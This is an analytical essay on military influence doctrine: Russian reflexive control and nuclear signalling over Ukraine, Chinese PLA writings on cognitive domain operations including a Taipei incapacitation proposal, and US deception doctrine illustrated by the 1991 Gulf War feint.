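Western inaction is even easier to explain without reflexive control. The commitments that Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine in 1994 provided for it to seek help through the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* describes Moscow's mixture of force, information warfare and implicit nuclear threats in 2014 and 2022 as consistent with "strategic deterrence", another Russian concept. If reflexive control and strategic deterrence both explain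 the same acts, those acts are weak evidence that planners were following either one.

### Nuclear threats and arms for Ukraine

Russian nuclear threats since 2022 are the best-documented case, partly because American officials have written about their own decisions. When Putin launched the invasion of Ukraine, he promised anyone who interfered consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". Three days later he ordered his nuclear forces into a "special regime of combat duty", a phrase that matched nothing in known Russian doctrine.

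Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (2025) covers more than 400 statements and actions by both sides between autumn 2021 and January 2025. Most of the Russian ones played up the danger that events would run out of control rather than making explicit threats.

The decisions Moscow wanted are fairly clear. According to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Fear and laughing on Russia's nuclear blackmail attempts in Ukraine*, there are strong indications that Russia also made nuclear threats in private talks to stop Western states from sending long-range weapons, combat aircraft and some armoured vehicles. Ukrinform's *Russia's 'nuclear saber-rattling' is part of Kremlin campaign to influence Western decision-makers* reports that in May 2024 a military blogger with a Kremlin award linked Russia's tactical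 nuclear exercises to the Western debate about letting Ukraine fire Western weapons into Russia.

Putin's nuclear threats had little to do with keeping Western troops out of Ukraine. In December 2021, before the invasion and the speeches that accompanied it, President Biden ruled out sending American soldiers. He wanted to avoid "World War III", so Russia's nuclear arsenal would probably have restrained him even without the threats.

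Weapons are a better test. Allison (2025), in *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine*, sets Russian warnings beside Western decisions:

| Step | Russian warning | Western decision |
|---|---|---|
| British Storm Shadow cruise missiles | The longer the range of Western weapons, the further Russia would push the threat from its borders (February 2023) | Britain supplied them in May 2023 |
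| F-16 fighters | "An unacceptable escalation" (May 2023) | Washington dropped its objections in June 2023 |
| German Taurus cruise missiles | Strikes on the German factories making them would be lawful (2023) | Chancellor Scholz refused throughout |
| Western long-range missiles fired into Russia | NATO countries would be "at war with Russia" (September 2024) | Washington allowed it in late 2024, after North Korean troops joined the war |

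Britain and Germany faced much the same warnings but decided differently, so the warnings alone did not determine the decisions. The warnings may have influenced Berlin because its filter had a weak link that London's lacked.

Lissner and Warden (2026), who both served in the Biden administration, write in *Ukraine and the New Way of War* that fear of escalation mostly did not drive Washington's decisions about what to send. They say that money was limited, American stocks were short, and officials thought air defences and artillery shells more useful than expensive missiles. But they concede that this fear delayed the long-range American ATACMS missiles, restricted military and intelligence cooperation inside Ukraine, and limited strikes on Russian territory, and that in retrospect Washington kept some of these limits longer than necessary. Former officials have an interest in presenting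 their decisions as well reasoned, so the concession is more credible than the general denial.

Allison similarly finds that the threats had "some success" in constraining aid and that American policy was overcautious from early 2023, but adds that nobody can establish causes without the records of the decisions. Anonymous officials told the *Washington Post* in 2023 that they asked whether Ukraine needed a weapon and could use it, whether the United States had it, and how Russia would respond, which was the only answer Moscow could affect.

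Russia's threats probably led to delays and restrictions, which is more than the older cases show, but the aid kept growing.

It is harder to say whether the caution was a mistake. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, disputes a Voice of America count of 135 Russian "nuclear threats" up to December 2024. He regards most as frightening allusions, or gestures without any change in the readiness of nuclear forces. The exception is late September and early October 2022, when public and secret evidence indicated that Russian commanders were preparing for a possible nuclear detonation to stop Ukrainian advances. William Burns, then director of the CIA, later spoke of a "genuine risk". The Russian lines held, so it remains unknown whether Russia would have used a nuclear weapon.

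If the risk was real, Western leaders were responding to accurate information. Lefebvre allowed for this, since a manipulator may send true information. But reflexive control is then hard to distinguish from ordinary deterrence. Allison explains the episode with an older American idea, the economist Thomas Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state deters its opponent by creating a danger that neither side fully controls.

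### How threats wear out

Russia's nuclear threats also lost much of their effect. *Russia's Nuclear Signalling Problem* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, attributes significant Western restraint in 2022 to the threats but finds much less by 2024, because governments had watched Russia repeat its warnings without carrying them out. 112.ua's *Russia changes the nature of "nuclear saber-rattling" towards Western countries* reports that a Russian official admitted to the *Washington Post* that the threats "scare no one".

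Suppose an official in 2022 thinks Russia is as likely to be bluffing as to mean its warnings. Suppose also that if Russia means them, it has a 30 per cent chance of retaliating each time someone crosses a red line, and that if it is bluffing, it never retaliates. After five crossings without retaliation, the chance that Russia means its warnings falls from 50 to about 14 per cent (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168, and 0.168 ÷ 1.168 ≈ 0.14). But Western governments took small steps, which were safer but revealed less about whether Russia was bluffing. They sent shorter-range missiles before ATACMS and accepted strikes on Crimea before strikes on Russia. If a Russia that meant its warnings had only a 10 per cent chance of retaliating against each small step, five steps without retaliation would lower the estimate only to about 37 per cent.

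The calculation treats all red lines alike, but they probably weren't. Lissner and Warden write that Moscow seemed to consider nuclear use most seriously when its front line faced a rout, rather than in response to strikes on its territory. Five harmless missile deliveries are therefore weak evidence of what Russia would do if its army collapsed.

*The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* argues that the Kremlin used the same approach on President Trump, who delayed major weapons deliveries and sanctions for nine months before losing patience in October 2025. Putin was also promising negotiations at the time, and Trump had campaigned on ending the war quickly, so it is hard to know how much the threats contributed to the delay.

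### The invasion of 2022

Russia, the state that developed reflexive control, badly misjudged Ukraine in February 2022. Reflexive control requires close knowledge of the enemy, and Russia was unusually well placed to have it. Wadenstrom describes how Russia's security service, the FSB, enlarged its Ukraine department, assigned officers to particular regions, and built networks of agents and potential collaborators. Moscow also had close ties to Ukrainian politicians, including former president Viktor Yanukovych. The planners apparently expected the Ukrainian government to fall or flee, but it stayed, and much of the population joined the resistance.

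Wadenstrom blames feedback, because the service that received money to build influence in Ukraine also reported on its own progress. He compares this to *pripiski*, the Soviet habit of padding production figures. In Uzbekistan in the 1980s, for example, officials reported cotton that nobody had grown. Commanders likewise reported units as full and radios as delivered when they were not. He admits that it is difficult to establish exactly how the Kremlin formed its picture of Ukraine, and that Putin may simply have favoured reports that confirmed his views.

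Whether or not Washington also misled Moscow, as some Chinese authors claim, the Kremlin largely misjudged the Russian army on its own. Western analysts overestimated it too. *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (Renz) reviews the debate over why, in which some critics blame a focus on counting troops and technology. Russian exaggerations of the army's strength were not reflexive control if they misled the Kremlin as well as foreign governments.

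The invasion counts against the common assumption that Russia is especially good at modelling its opponents, but it does not refute the theory. Nothing shows that the planners used Lefebvre's methods, and the plan might have gone better if Russian troops had kept the runway at Hostomel, near Kyiv, open for the transport aircraft waiting to land. In Chausov's terms, there was an enormous gap between the result the plan promised and the result it guaranteed.

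### The sceptics' case

Many examples are called "reflexive control" only after the event. King's thesis applies the label to cases from the Second Chechen War to the American election of 2016, and concludes that Russian disinformation has "essentially achieved Reflexive Control over Russia's opponents". King treats frequent use in recent conflicts as proof that the method works, but this shows only that its users believe it works.

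*Reflexive Control and Cognitive Vulnerability in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* notes that analysts and American officials asserted that Russia used reflexive control in the election but said little about how it affected voters' thinking. The study argues that Russia managed to use reflexive control without the close knowledge of its target that the theory traditionally requires. Without that knowledge, reflexive control is hard to distinguish from propaganda.

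Russians also apply the term too loosely. Thomas quotes a Russian colonel who called the 1995 shelling of a Sarajevo market an excellent example of reflexive control because, he claimed, someone had made it look like something it wasn't. The UN war crimes tribunal later found that Bosnian Serb forces had fired the shell.

Failures also go uncounted. Suppose an intelligence service tries forty schemes, and in ten of them the target would have done what the service wanted anyway. The service will have ten apparent successes even if its method does nothing. If historians hear only about those ten, the method will seem to work every time.

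Western writers may also exaggerate the theory's importance in Russian planning. Yüksel ranks reflexive control among five fundamental concepts of Russian military thought, partly on the basis of 43 articles from *Military Thought*. But he chose these articles because they discussed or used the concepts he was studying, so they can't show how common those concepts are. The "Gerasimov doctrine", a supposed Russian blueprint for hybrid war, was an earlier exaggeration of this kind. Mark Galeotti, the British analyst who coined the phrase, apologised for it in 2018. *El Reflexive Control, entre la leyenda y la realidad*, a Spanish article, tries to separate reflexive control from ideas like this and urges readers to study it within its own scientific tradition.

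### Is it pseudoscience?

Some critics go further and call reflexive control pseudoscience. They have a point, because its supporters can explain any result. If the enemy does what the planner wanted, they can say the method worked. If he doesn't, they can say he saw through it or the planner misread his filter. The mathematics does little to prevent this, because it depends on the commander's guesses about the enemy. King notes that Lefebvre and his co-author Smolyan acknowledged that a commander in the field may not be able to know how the enemy makes decisions.

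Thomas unintentionally gives another reason to doubt the theory. He reports that E. T. Nozawa, an analyst at Lockheed Martin, matched the parts of Russian reflexive theory to the philosophy of Charles Sanders Peirce, who died in 1914. Nozawa paired "feelings" with aesthetics and "free will" with ethics. On this view, Peirce's philosophy could easily replace the Russian theory. If so, it is hard to see what testable predictions the theory makes about an enemy commander.

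The charge of pseudoscience applies more to the claims made for reflexive control than to Lefebvre's notation, which is at least coherent. The theory becomes pseudoscience when someone presents it as a proven way to steer governments.

Defenders can reply that planners don't need sound mathematics. Ionov saw a close link between reflexive control and advertising, and listed "sell the holes, not the drill" among its techniques. Advertisers have done well without a settled theory of the mind. Similarly, a checklist that makes an officer ask what the enemy believes about him may improve a plan even if the algebra behind it is useless. For Russia's opponents, whether the theory is true also matters less than whether Russian officers act on it. *Russian reflexive control* (Giles, Sherr and Seaboyer, 2018), a study for Canada's defence research agency, examined how the method had worked, how to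 counter it, and how Canada's own forces might apply it.

This is a good reason to study the method, but not evidence that it works. A loose theory can also do harm if it makes planners overconfident in their knowledge of the enemy, and the invasion of Ukraine shows how damaging such overconfidence can be. A staff college could test the method fairly cheaply by teaching it to one group of officers, giving another group an ordinary deception manual, and having both plan against the same live opponents. Each group would write down beforehand which decision it wanted the opponents to make, and the college would count how often they made it.

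## What do Chinese military writings say about cognitive domain operations?

The PLA uses the term "cognitive domain operations" for operations meant to shape how an adversary's leaders, troops and public perceive, think and decide. Unlike reflexive control, the idea has no founder or standard text. It grew out of the PLA's political and propaganda work, and engineers, military doctors and strategists have since added to it. People who don't read Chinese know it largely through Beauchamp-Mustafaga, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. His *Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare* (2023) surveys PLA textbooks, journals, newspapers and patents, but the research ended in December 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

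### The Three Warfares

In the early to mid-2000s the PLA developed a scheme called the Three Warfares. Psychological warfare targets enemy leaders and troops, public opinion warfare targets the enemy population and international opinion, and legal warfare uses the law to justify China's actions and discredit the enemy's. If Belmar followed this scheme, it would feed Arvenia's minister false reports, tell foreign newspapers that the southern ports wanted to change sides, and publish a legal opinion claiming that the strait had always belonged to Belmar.

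The PLA's 2011 dictionary defines psychological warfare as operations that use specific information and media to influence the target's psychology and behaviour, which could cover almost any message. The 2006 textbook *Science of Campaigns* is more precise, separating attacks on the enemy's "psychology of understanding", which deceive commanders into making mistakes, from attacks on the "psychology of conviction", which use propaganda to break the troops' will to fight.

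The 2001 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, already described a "strategic" psychological warfare that continues in peacetime and is aimed at whole populations, but "its chief target is the enemy strategic decision-making staff". The aim was to make these people misjudge the situation and lose the will to resist, so that China could win without a fight.

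### War in three domains

Many PLA authors now divide war into a physical domain of troops, weapons and terrain, an information domain of signals, data and networks, and a cognitive domain of perception, judgement, belief and will. For example, an air force trying to get past a radar station could bomb it (physical), feed it false echoes (information), or stage so many false alarms that the officer on duty stops trusting the screen (cognitive).

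The PLA took much of its thinking on the cognitive domain from the United States. A 2006 American manual on information operations had already called the cognitive "dimension" the most important of three. But *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024), testimony to a congressional commission, argues that the PLA's deeper motive is the security of the Communist Party. The Party's leaders had watched protesters organise through social media and bring down governments in the Arab Spring. Zeng Huafeng and Shi Haiming, of the National University of Defense Technology, popularised the cognitive domain in a 2014 book, *Command of the Mind*, which blamed the collapse of the Soviet Union on a long American attack on its people's beliefs.

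PLA theorists treat cognition as a domain, and they assume that an army can seize control of each domain, as it can win command of the air. They therefore write about command of the mind, cognitive confrontation and cognitive deterrence. The analogy is doubtful because an air force with command of the air can keep enemy aircraft out and see that it has done so, but it is hard to say what commanding a mind would involve or how a general would know he had done it.

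By the late 2010s, "cognitive domain operations" had become the PLA's main term for online influence, and the testimony describes the concept as an update of the Three Warfares for the age of AI. Authors still use the term in different ways. Zeng applies it to the values and historical memory of whole societies. In 2018, researchers at Base 311, the only known PLA unit dedicated to influence operations, used it for manipulating social media. In 2020, Guo Yunfei, then president of the PLA's Information Engineering University, applied it to technologies that act on individual brains.

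The concept also fits the PLA's expectations about intelligentized warfare, its term for war in which AI drives sensing, command and weapons. A 2021 article in *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, argued that human decisions matter more as wars become intelligentized, so the commander's brain becomes the high ground. Beauchamp-Mustafaga could not tell whether these writers think leaders' decisions have become more important or only that technology has made those decisions easier to influence.

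### Four aims for the brain

Guo and others sort their ambitions into reading, controlling, resembling and strengthening the brain.

Reading the brain means finding out what a person perceives, feels or intends. Guo noted that researchers had used brain scans to reconstruct images that people were looking at, and he hoped to gather intelligence on enemies this way. But few enemy ministers would agree to a brain scan, and most of the methods that PLA authors mention don't work secretly or at a distance.

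Controlling the brain means disturbing or steering it from outside with electricity, magnetism, microwaves, sound or drugs. Chinese military writers imagine using it to make enemy soldiers change their orders, drop their weapons or even kill themselves. The evidence for such effects is mostly anecdotal. In 2020 Jin Canrong, a professor at Renmin University, claimed that a Chinese microwave weapon had made Indian soldiers vomit and abandon a hilltop. The Indian army called the claim baseless. Several PLA articles repeat a story that American forces persuaded Somalis to surrender by projecting an image of Jesus into a sandstorm.

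The other two aims have little to do with manipulating an enemy. Resembling the brain means using it as a model for better computers, and strengthening it means improving the attention, memory and stress tolerance of China's own troops.

Some PLA researchers are sceptical too. In 2019, scientists at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences criticised colleagues for promoting "neocortical warfare", an American idea from the 1990s that some Chinese authors had interpreted as direct interference with the enemy's cortex. They found that foreign researchers had largely abandoned the idea by 2004, a year before Chinese researchers took it up. One author they criticised, Feng Zhengzhi of an army medical university, proposed a "psycho-virus" that same year, which would attack enemies through devices connecting their brains to computers.

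In *Winning Without Fighting, Revisited*, a July 2026 research note, Landoni argues that such ideas have since become more central, because more military universities and laboratories now work on the brain and the state funds some of them. Researchers at two PLA universities have reportedly steered drones and vehicles with neural signals. But a volunteer steering a drone this way cooperates with the machine, which an enemy general would not do. Landoni also cautions that the ambitions may not be technically achievable.

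### Five steps, and the hardest one

PLA authors describe the process of psychological warfare in more conventional terms. RAND's reconstruction of this process relies mainly on a 2016 book by Liao Dongsheng, a leading PLA specialist, about how to measure the effects of psychological warfare.

| Step | What happens | Technology of most interest to PLA authors |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The attacker gathers information about the target and its surroundings | Big data |
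| Content creation | The attacker tailors a message to the target | Software that generates or alters text, sound and video |
| Transmission | The message travels through a channel that reaches the target | None stands out |
| Target's processing | The target takes in the message and interprets it | Cognitive modelling, subliminal messages |
| Feedback | The attacker compares the reaction with the intended one, adjusts the message and repeats | Big data, brain imaging |

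A Western psychological operations officer would find most of this familiar. The process is a feedback loop, so it suits a large audience better than a single leader. An attacker who posts a rumour can read thousands of replies and write a better rumour the next day. If he instead sends a minister a false report, he sees only one decision, weeks later, and she may have made it for other reasons.

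Zeng called the target's processing of the message the least controllable part of psychological warfare. PLA authors hope to solve this problem with cognitive modelling, which means building computer models of how particular people or groups think in order to predict or steer their decisions.

In 2018 Liao and two colleagues from the National University of Defense Technology described cognitive modelling as the simulation of perception, attention, memory, learning and problem-solving. They saw three uses for it in psychological warfare. Planners could test their theories on a model, and so extend their work from enemy soldiers to whole societies. Trainers could simulate a target and the information around it, and watch how its emotions and attitudes changed. Evaluators could estimate whether an operation had worked. Liao's team conceded that existing models gave incomplete insight, and that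 it is much easier to collect data on your own soldiers than on the enemy. Beauchamp-Mustafaga adds that a model built from Chinese troops could be wrong about foreign leaders.

It would also be hard to test whether a model of a leader was accurate. Suppose an institute tests its model of a foreign president against ten past crises in which he either escalated or held back. A model that guesses at random has about a 5 per cent chance of getting at least eight right (56 of 1,024 equally likely outcomes). If the institute tries twenty such models, the chance that at least one does this well is about two in three (1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.68). The institute might then present that model to the leadership as 80 per cent accurate. Models of social media users do not have this problem, because researchers can test them on thousands of new cases every day.

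PLA authors are nonetheless ambitious. A 2021 article on wargames predicted that AI would model human decisions so well that the brain would no longer be "the forbidden area of modeling". Beauchamp-Mustafaga worries most that Beijing might come to trust such models' predictions in a crisis.

### Degrading leaders' decisions

RAND found broad agreement in PLA texts on five objectives for cognitive domain operations: to degrade enemy leaders' decisions, weaken their troops' will to fight, undermine public support for the war, undermine the enemy government from within, and support deterrence.

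The most conventional proposal is to corrupt the intelligence that leaders receive. A 2013 textbook from the Academy of Military Science recommends planting false information in the enemy's information systems so that commanders make wrong decisions. In 2020, researchers at the Information Engineering University wrote that deepfakes had made false intelligence "quite simple" to produce. They were ostensibly discussing American intelligence and the dangers to China. PLA writers often frame their discussions this way, which makes it hard to tell whether they are warning about a tactic or proposing to use it.

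Other writings propose impersonating leaders. A 2005 article by researchers at the PLA's Xi'an Political Institute suggested releasing doctored images and speeches of a country's leaders to cause public chaos, and having hackers send false orders to its commanders. In 2011, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology proposed imitating the voices of national leaders and battlefield commanders to mislead enemy decision-makers. They proposed giving enemy elites both truth and falsehoods, the general population falsehoods, and troops selectively broadcast truth. Telling troops the truth makes sense, since soldiers can often check claims about their own front.

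Two other researchers proposed "public opinion decapitation" in 2006. The attacker demonises the enemy leader in the mass media and spreads stories that sow discord, until the leader's subordinates no longer obey him. The researchers' example was the American treatment of Saddam Hussein in 2003. This method would limit the leader's ability to act on his judgement without changing the judgement itself.

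Some writings also propose pressuring leaders personally. The military futurist Wu Mingxi, in a 2020 book on intelligentized warfare, described a database of enemy leaders' finances, contacts, values, likes and dislikes. He meant it for finding and killing them, and cited the American strike on the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. Beauchamp-Mustafaga infers that the same data could be used for psychological warfare tailored to individual leaders.

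Chinese military writers rarely specify which decision they want the enemy leader to make. They mostly write about causing "wrong" or "incorrect" decisions, which is closer to what Chotikul called destructive reflexive control than to Lefebvre's 1984 definition. The main exceptions are surrender and an American decision to stay out of a war over Taiwan.

Chinese military writings offer little evidence that cognitive domain operations work, and most of it comes from American wars. A 2016 PLA article reported that American emails and text messages to commanders affected Iraqi officers more in 2003 than tens of millions of leaflets did. But those commanders had little hope of beating the invading army, so the messages may have done little to persuade them.

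According to *Total War on Taipei* (Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2026), PLA analysts believe the United States deliberately deceived Russia into underestimating Ukraine. They call the early American assessment that Russia would win quickly a "cognitive smoke bomb". The assessment was more likely just wrong. If PLA authors mistake other countries' errors for successful manipulation, they will overestimate how well manipulation works.

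### Precision cognitive attacks

After ChatGPT's release, PLA authors began to write about "precision cognitive attacks", which are influence operations tailored to small groups or individuals. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission that one article described a system that would use big data to profile each user, work out the user's preferences, then write and deliver suitable material. An article co-written by a researcher at a Chinese defence electronics company described software agents with their own personalities and political leanings, which would post on social media, reply to other users and hold long conversations with them. Other authors hope to divide a society by enclosing people in "information cocoons" of like-minded content.

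Two authors writing in *PLA Daily* in 2023 dealt more directly with leaders. They suggested that generative AI could forge a political target's face, voice and emotions, and produce content to suit that target's preferences. But "portraits" of a target's preferences depend on the traces people leave online, which reveal more about an ordinary user than about a defence minister, whose staff may write her posts and who gets her most important information elsewhere. The method therefore seems better suited to the voters in Arvenia's ports than to the minister, unless the attacker has stolen her correspondence.

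At the time of the February 2024 testimony, there was no direct evidence that the PLA was using generative AI for influence operations, although Beauchamp-Mustafaga judged it capable of doing so.

### A proposal for incapacitating Taipei

The most detailed recent text is a March 2025 article on "all-domain megacity incapacitation warfare" in the journal *Military Art*. The Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, oversees the journal and restricts it to military readers. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga described the article in July 2026. It never names Taipei, but it discusses China's legal claim to the city and guarding against intervention by "the strong enemy", meaning the United States.

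The authors include Senior Colonel Cheng Jinming, who leads a research institute within the Academy of Military Science; Lieutenant Colonel Li Hengrui of the same academy; and Lieutenant Colonel Wang Haiyuan, an instructor at the command college of the People's Armed Police, the force that controls unrest within China. Two researchers named Li Hengrui and Wang Haiyuan, probably the same people, co-wrote a 2019 article on operations in "smart cities" that suggested using deepfakes for psychological warfare. If so, they had been working on the idea for years.

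They propose three lines of effort:

- **Blockade.** The PLA would stop supplies from reaching the city and cut it off from outside information. It would strike command centres and communication hubs, and use jamming, cyberattacks and deepfakes against military systems, news networks and social media.
- **Precision strike.** Drones and special forces would kill commanders and the operators of critical equipment. Artillery and special forces would hit runways, electrical substations and sewage works. The authors would spare what is hard to rebuild, such as power plants, reservoirs and control towers, since China would need these afterwards.
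- **Cognitive attack.** Algorithms would deliver separate streams of propaganda to soldiers and civilians to convince them that Beijing's cause is just and that their own leaders are corrupt or incompetent. The streams would include deepfakes and "information munitions" hidden in videos on platforms such as Meta's and TikTok.

The plan describes cognitive attack as the "optimal means" of taking Taipei, and its other parts are supposed to make that attack effective. The goal is to make the city surrender quickly, not to occupy all of it or annihilate its defenders. A quick surrender would spare China a long war and perhaps an insurgency.

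The parts of the plan conflict with each other. A blockade that disables social media would also stop the propaganda that is supposed to spread there. The PLA could try to leave only its own channels open, but residents would then know that the messages came from the PLA. Strikes on commanders could remove the people with the authority to order a surrender. It is also unclear whether residents would be receptive to the attackers' case just after their sewage works had exploded. Hunger and fear would probably contribute more to any surrender than the videos would.

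The article is a proposal, not doctrine. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga take it seriously because of its authors' positions, the journal's standing, and the proposal's fit with "national total war", a strategy under which civilian institutions such as the media would join the war effort. They would see its use in exercises as evidence that the PLA was adopting it, and they acknowledge that China has not yet shown the national coordination the proposal requires.

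### How much the texts prove

The PLA's official vocabulary lags behind that of its journals. The 2011 dictionary mentions the cognitive domain but does not define "cognitive domain operations", a term that became popular only later. A 2020 textbook from the PLA's National Defense University includes a cognitive domain, in RAND's translation, among those in which the services fight together. But its list of new domains omits the cognitive domain and includes only space, networks, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology and intelligence. The testimony describes the view that the mind is the new focus of war as held by one group of researchers and not yet official.

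Some of these researchers may be competing for funding. Psychological warfare is difficult to measure, and the PLA increasingly plans its operations with quantitative models. Liao and his colleagues complained in 2018 that their field did not get due recognition under traditional methods of measurement, and proposed cognitive modelling as a remedy. He Fuchu, a general and biologist, argued in 2015 that the physical side of war was near its limits, since missiles could hardly gain more range or speed, and that biotechnology deserved the investment instead, although the PLA was developing an improved intercontinental missile at the time. A 2016 article urged the airborne troops to take up cognitive domain operations, but most of its advice repeated what the PLA had been saying about psychological warfare for years.

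Reported training has been much more modest than the theory. In 2018 Chinese state television showed what was probably the army's only experimental psychological warfare unit. The unit dropped leaflets from drones, fired them from homemade launchers, and broadcast folk songs and propaganda in local dialects. Secret units may do more. The *Military Art* article shows that officers write more bluntly when they don't expect foreign readers.

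*How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan* (Takagi, 2026) reviews military theory essays published in *PLA Daily* in 2023 and 2024. It finds that the essays discuss AI widely, but mainly for battlefield awareness, decision support and unmanned weapons. Their discussion of cognitive domain operations is mostly about mass persuasion. The boldest ideas, including intimidating elites and directly manipulating senior decision-makers, remain "largely theoretical".

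The Pentagon sounds more alarmed. Its *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) says that Beijing "almost certainly" considers cognitive domain operations "a key component of its pressure campaign against Taiwan", according to DefenseScoop (2025). This is compatible with Takagi's finding, because a campaign to wear down a society is mass persuasion. The 2023 edition warned that in a crisis the PLA "could" use digital influence operations to "confuse or deceive adversary decision makers". Neither statement shows that the PLA has manipulated a foreign leader's decision.

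Takagi's review suggests that PLA authors' interest in key decision-makers has produced few practical plans. Even the restricted Taipei article treats commanders mainly as targets to kill and directs its persuasion at soldiers and residents. PLA texts are therefore good evidence that officers want to influence enemy leaders, but they offer little evidence that officers know how to do it.

### Cognitive domain operations and reflexive control

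| | Reflexive control | Cognitive domain operations |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Usually a particular commander or government | Leaders, troops, whole societies and sometimes third countries |
| Method | Model the opponent's reasoning, find the weak link in his filter and pass him selected information | Collect data, tailor content, deliver it widely and adjust it to the reaction |
| Use of force | One tool among many, such as a limited strike or a threat | In the Taipei proposal, blockade and strikes prepare the way for persuasion |

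Cognitive modelling is the closest Chinese counterpart to the study of an enemy's filter. The 2018 article on cognitive modelling is about how a mind processes a message, whereas Lefebvre's notation records what the opponent thinks you think. Such a model might predict that a minister will believe a report about northern landing craft, but not necessarily that she will ask why Belmar let her see them.

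PLA writers don't insist, as Lefebvre did in 1984, that the enemy choose freely, and those who hope to stun, drug or starve the enemy into compliance have abandoned the idea of free choice altogether.

Borrowing probably explains little of the resemblance between the two. PLA researchers have studied Russian psychological warfare, including its use in the wars in Chechnya and Georgia, but they have written much more about American psychological warfare since 2000, according to RAND's count of their articles.

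## How do the United States and its allies pursue the same aim?

American officers seldom write about controlling an enemy's mind, but they have long planned operations to make enemy commanders make bad decisions. In 1944 and 1945, a secret US Army unit of about 1,100 men staged 21 deceptions against the Germans. The Pentagon now has a manual for such operations and, since 2026, a separate programme on cognitive warfare.

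### What the manual asks of a planner

In *Military Deception* (2012), the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to target the enemy decision-maker with the authority to make the decision they want. The enemy's satellites and agents only carry the false story to that person. In a later revision, they specified that the target may be a military or "other valid" decision-maker, which leaves room for civilians.

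Planners first write a deception goal, the advantage their side will gain. They then write a deception objective, what the enemy must do or not do to produce that advantage. In one example, the goal is superior combat power along the main line of attack, and the objective is for the enemy to keep his armoured reserve out of the way for the first 36 hours. "The enemy believes we will attack in the north" would not count as an objective, because he could believe it and still leave his tanks in the south.

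Next, planners write the false story as if it were the enemy's intelligence estimate, and list anything the enemy might see that contradicts it. They can hide that evidence, knock out the sensor that would detect it, work it into the story, or accept the risk. The doctrine allows one looser kind of deception, which only confuses foreign intelligence services and need not produce any particular action.

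The manual also lists eleven maxims. The first, "Magruder's principle", holds that it is generally easier to make a target keep a belief than to change it. The example is the German offensive in the Ardennes in 1944. The Germans named it "Watch on the Rhine", which sounded defensive, and the Americans already expected the Germans to defend.

Reflexive control relies on the same tendency when it exploits a commander's filter. A defender who thinks an attack in the north is very likely may keep expecting it after he sees real preparations in the south, because he knows they could be fake.

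### The landing that never came

The best test of this doctrine may be the 1991 Gulf War, because American forces later captured recordings of Iraqi leaders' meetings. Iraq had occupied Kuwait, and a US-led coalition planned to send its main force through the desert to the west and attack the Iraqi army from the flank and rear.

*Operation Desert Deception* (Breitenbach, 1991) explains that the planners wanted Iraq to keep its best armoured divisions, including the Republican Guard, facing the coast and the Wadi al-Batin, a valley on Kuwait's western border. They wanted Iraq to believe that the main attack would come up the valley, supported by a Marine landing from the Gulf. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in the Persian Gulf, 1990-1991*, the Marine commander, General Walter Boomer, also wanted to overload the Iraqis with misleading signals.

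Much of the story was true. Westermeyer's *Shattered Amphibious Dreams* describes how Marine brigades waited on ships and rehearsed landings, sometimes in front of reporters. Planners were preparing a real landing until 2 February 1991, when General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, ruled it out because of Iraqi mines and the damage it would do to Kuwait. He still kept up the threat of a landing. Battleships shelled the coast, and before dawn on 25 February ten helicopters flew towards a Kuwaiti port, rose so that Iraqi radar would see them, and turned back.

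Iraqi commanders clearly took the threat of a landing from the sea seriously. They kept five infantry divisions on the coast and mined the water, and the coalition later found a sand-table model of the beach defences in a Kuwait City school. The commander of the 1st Marine Division, James Myatt, guessed that 40 to 50 per cent of Iraq's artillery pointed out to sea. Marines had an interest in crediting the landing force, which never landed, but the mines and the model are evidence independent of their accounts.

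The recordings suggest that on 24 February, the first day of the ground war, Saddam Hussein took reports of an attack in the west for a trick to draw his forces out of Kuwait. When officers suggested moving troops from Kuwait to meet it, he chose to wait. He also called the two corps on the Kuwaiti coast his right and left wings, as if the front faced the sea. That November he told his ministers that Iraq had been right to discount a landing, and without the recordings historians might have had only this later account.

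It is harder to show that he would otherwise have decided differently. Iraq was worried about a landing early on, and captured Iraqi generals said they had thought it impossible to mass an army in a desert where their own units got lost. Coalition aircraft also made any large movement dangerous. The clearest sign that the deception had an effect is that the Iraqis sent another armoured brigade and more artillery into the valley after American probes there on 1 February. The deception probably strengthened a mistake Iraq was already making, as Magruder's principle would suggest.

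Breitenbach, an American lieutenant colonel, thought the threat of a landing worked too well. Iraqi units in south-eastern Kuwait pulled back about 40 kilometres, so the Marines advanced faster than planned and Schwarzkopf launched the western attack 18 hours early. Further feints may then have hurried the retreat of a Republican Guard division that the coalition had hoped to trap. Breitenbach was writing four months after the war and relied heavily on the timing of these events, but the Iraqis also had other reasons to leave after weeks of bombing. Still, he is right that fear of a landing could make an enemy retreat when the planners needed it to stay.

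### The Pentagon's 2026 initiative

The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office is starting a programme to develop cognitive warfare tools within three to five years, according to The Washington Times (2026). Sam Gray, the office's chief technology officer for autonomy and AI, told a defence industry conference in Honolulu that the aim was to "disrupt the cognition and the thinking ability of an adversary or person" and to influence what adversaries perceive and do.

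Gray contrasted this with the inflatable tanks of the Second World War. He argued that such displays matter less now because AI can produce similar effects digitally and reach more people. One project, Basic Information Awareness Operations, will use commercial technology to detect enemy material and to produce text, video and audio. Gray also wants to measure whether a narrative worked and retrain the models if it did not.

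Gray's test of success was "Did it resonate like we thought it was going to?" This is a lower bar than the one in the deception manual, under which a story succeeds only if somebody acts on it. Gray's test is also easier to apply to a large audience than to one general. The programme as he described it is closer to the PLA's cycle of posting, measuring and adjusting than to the 1991 feint.

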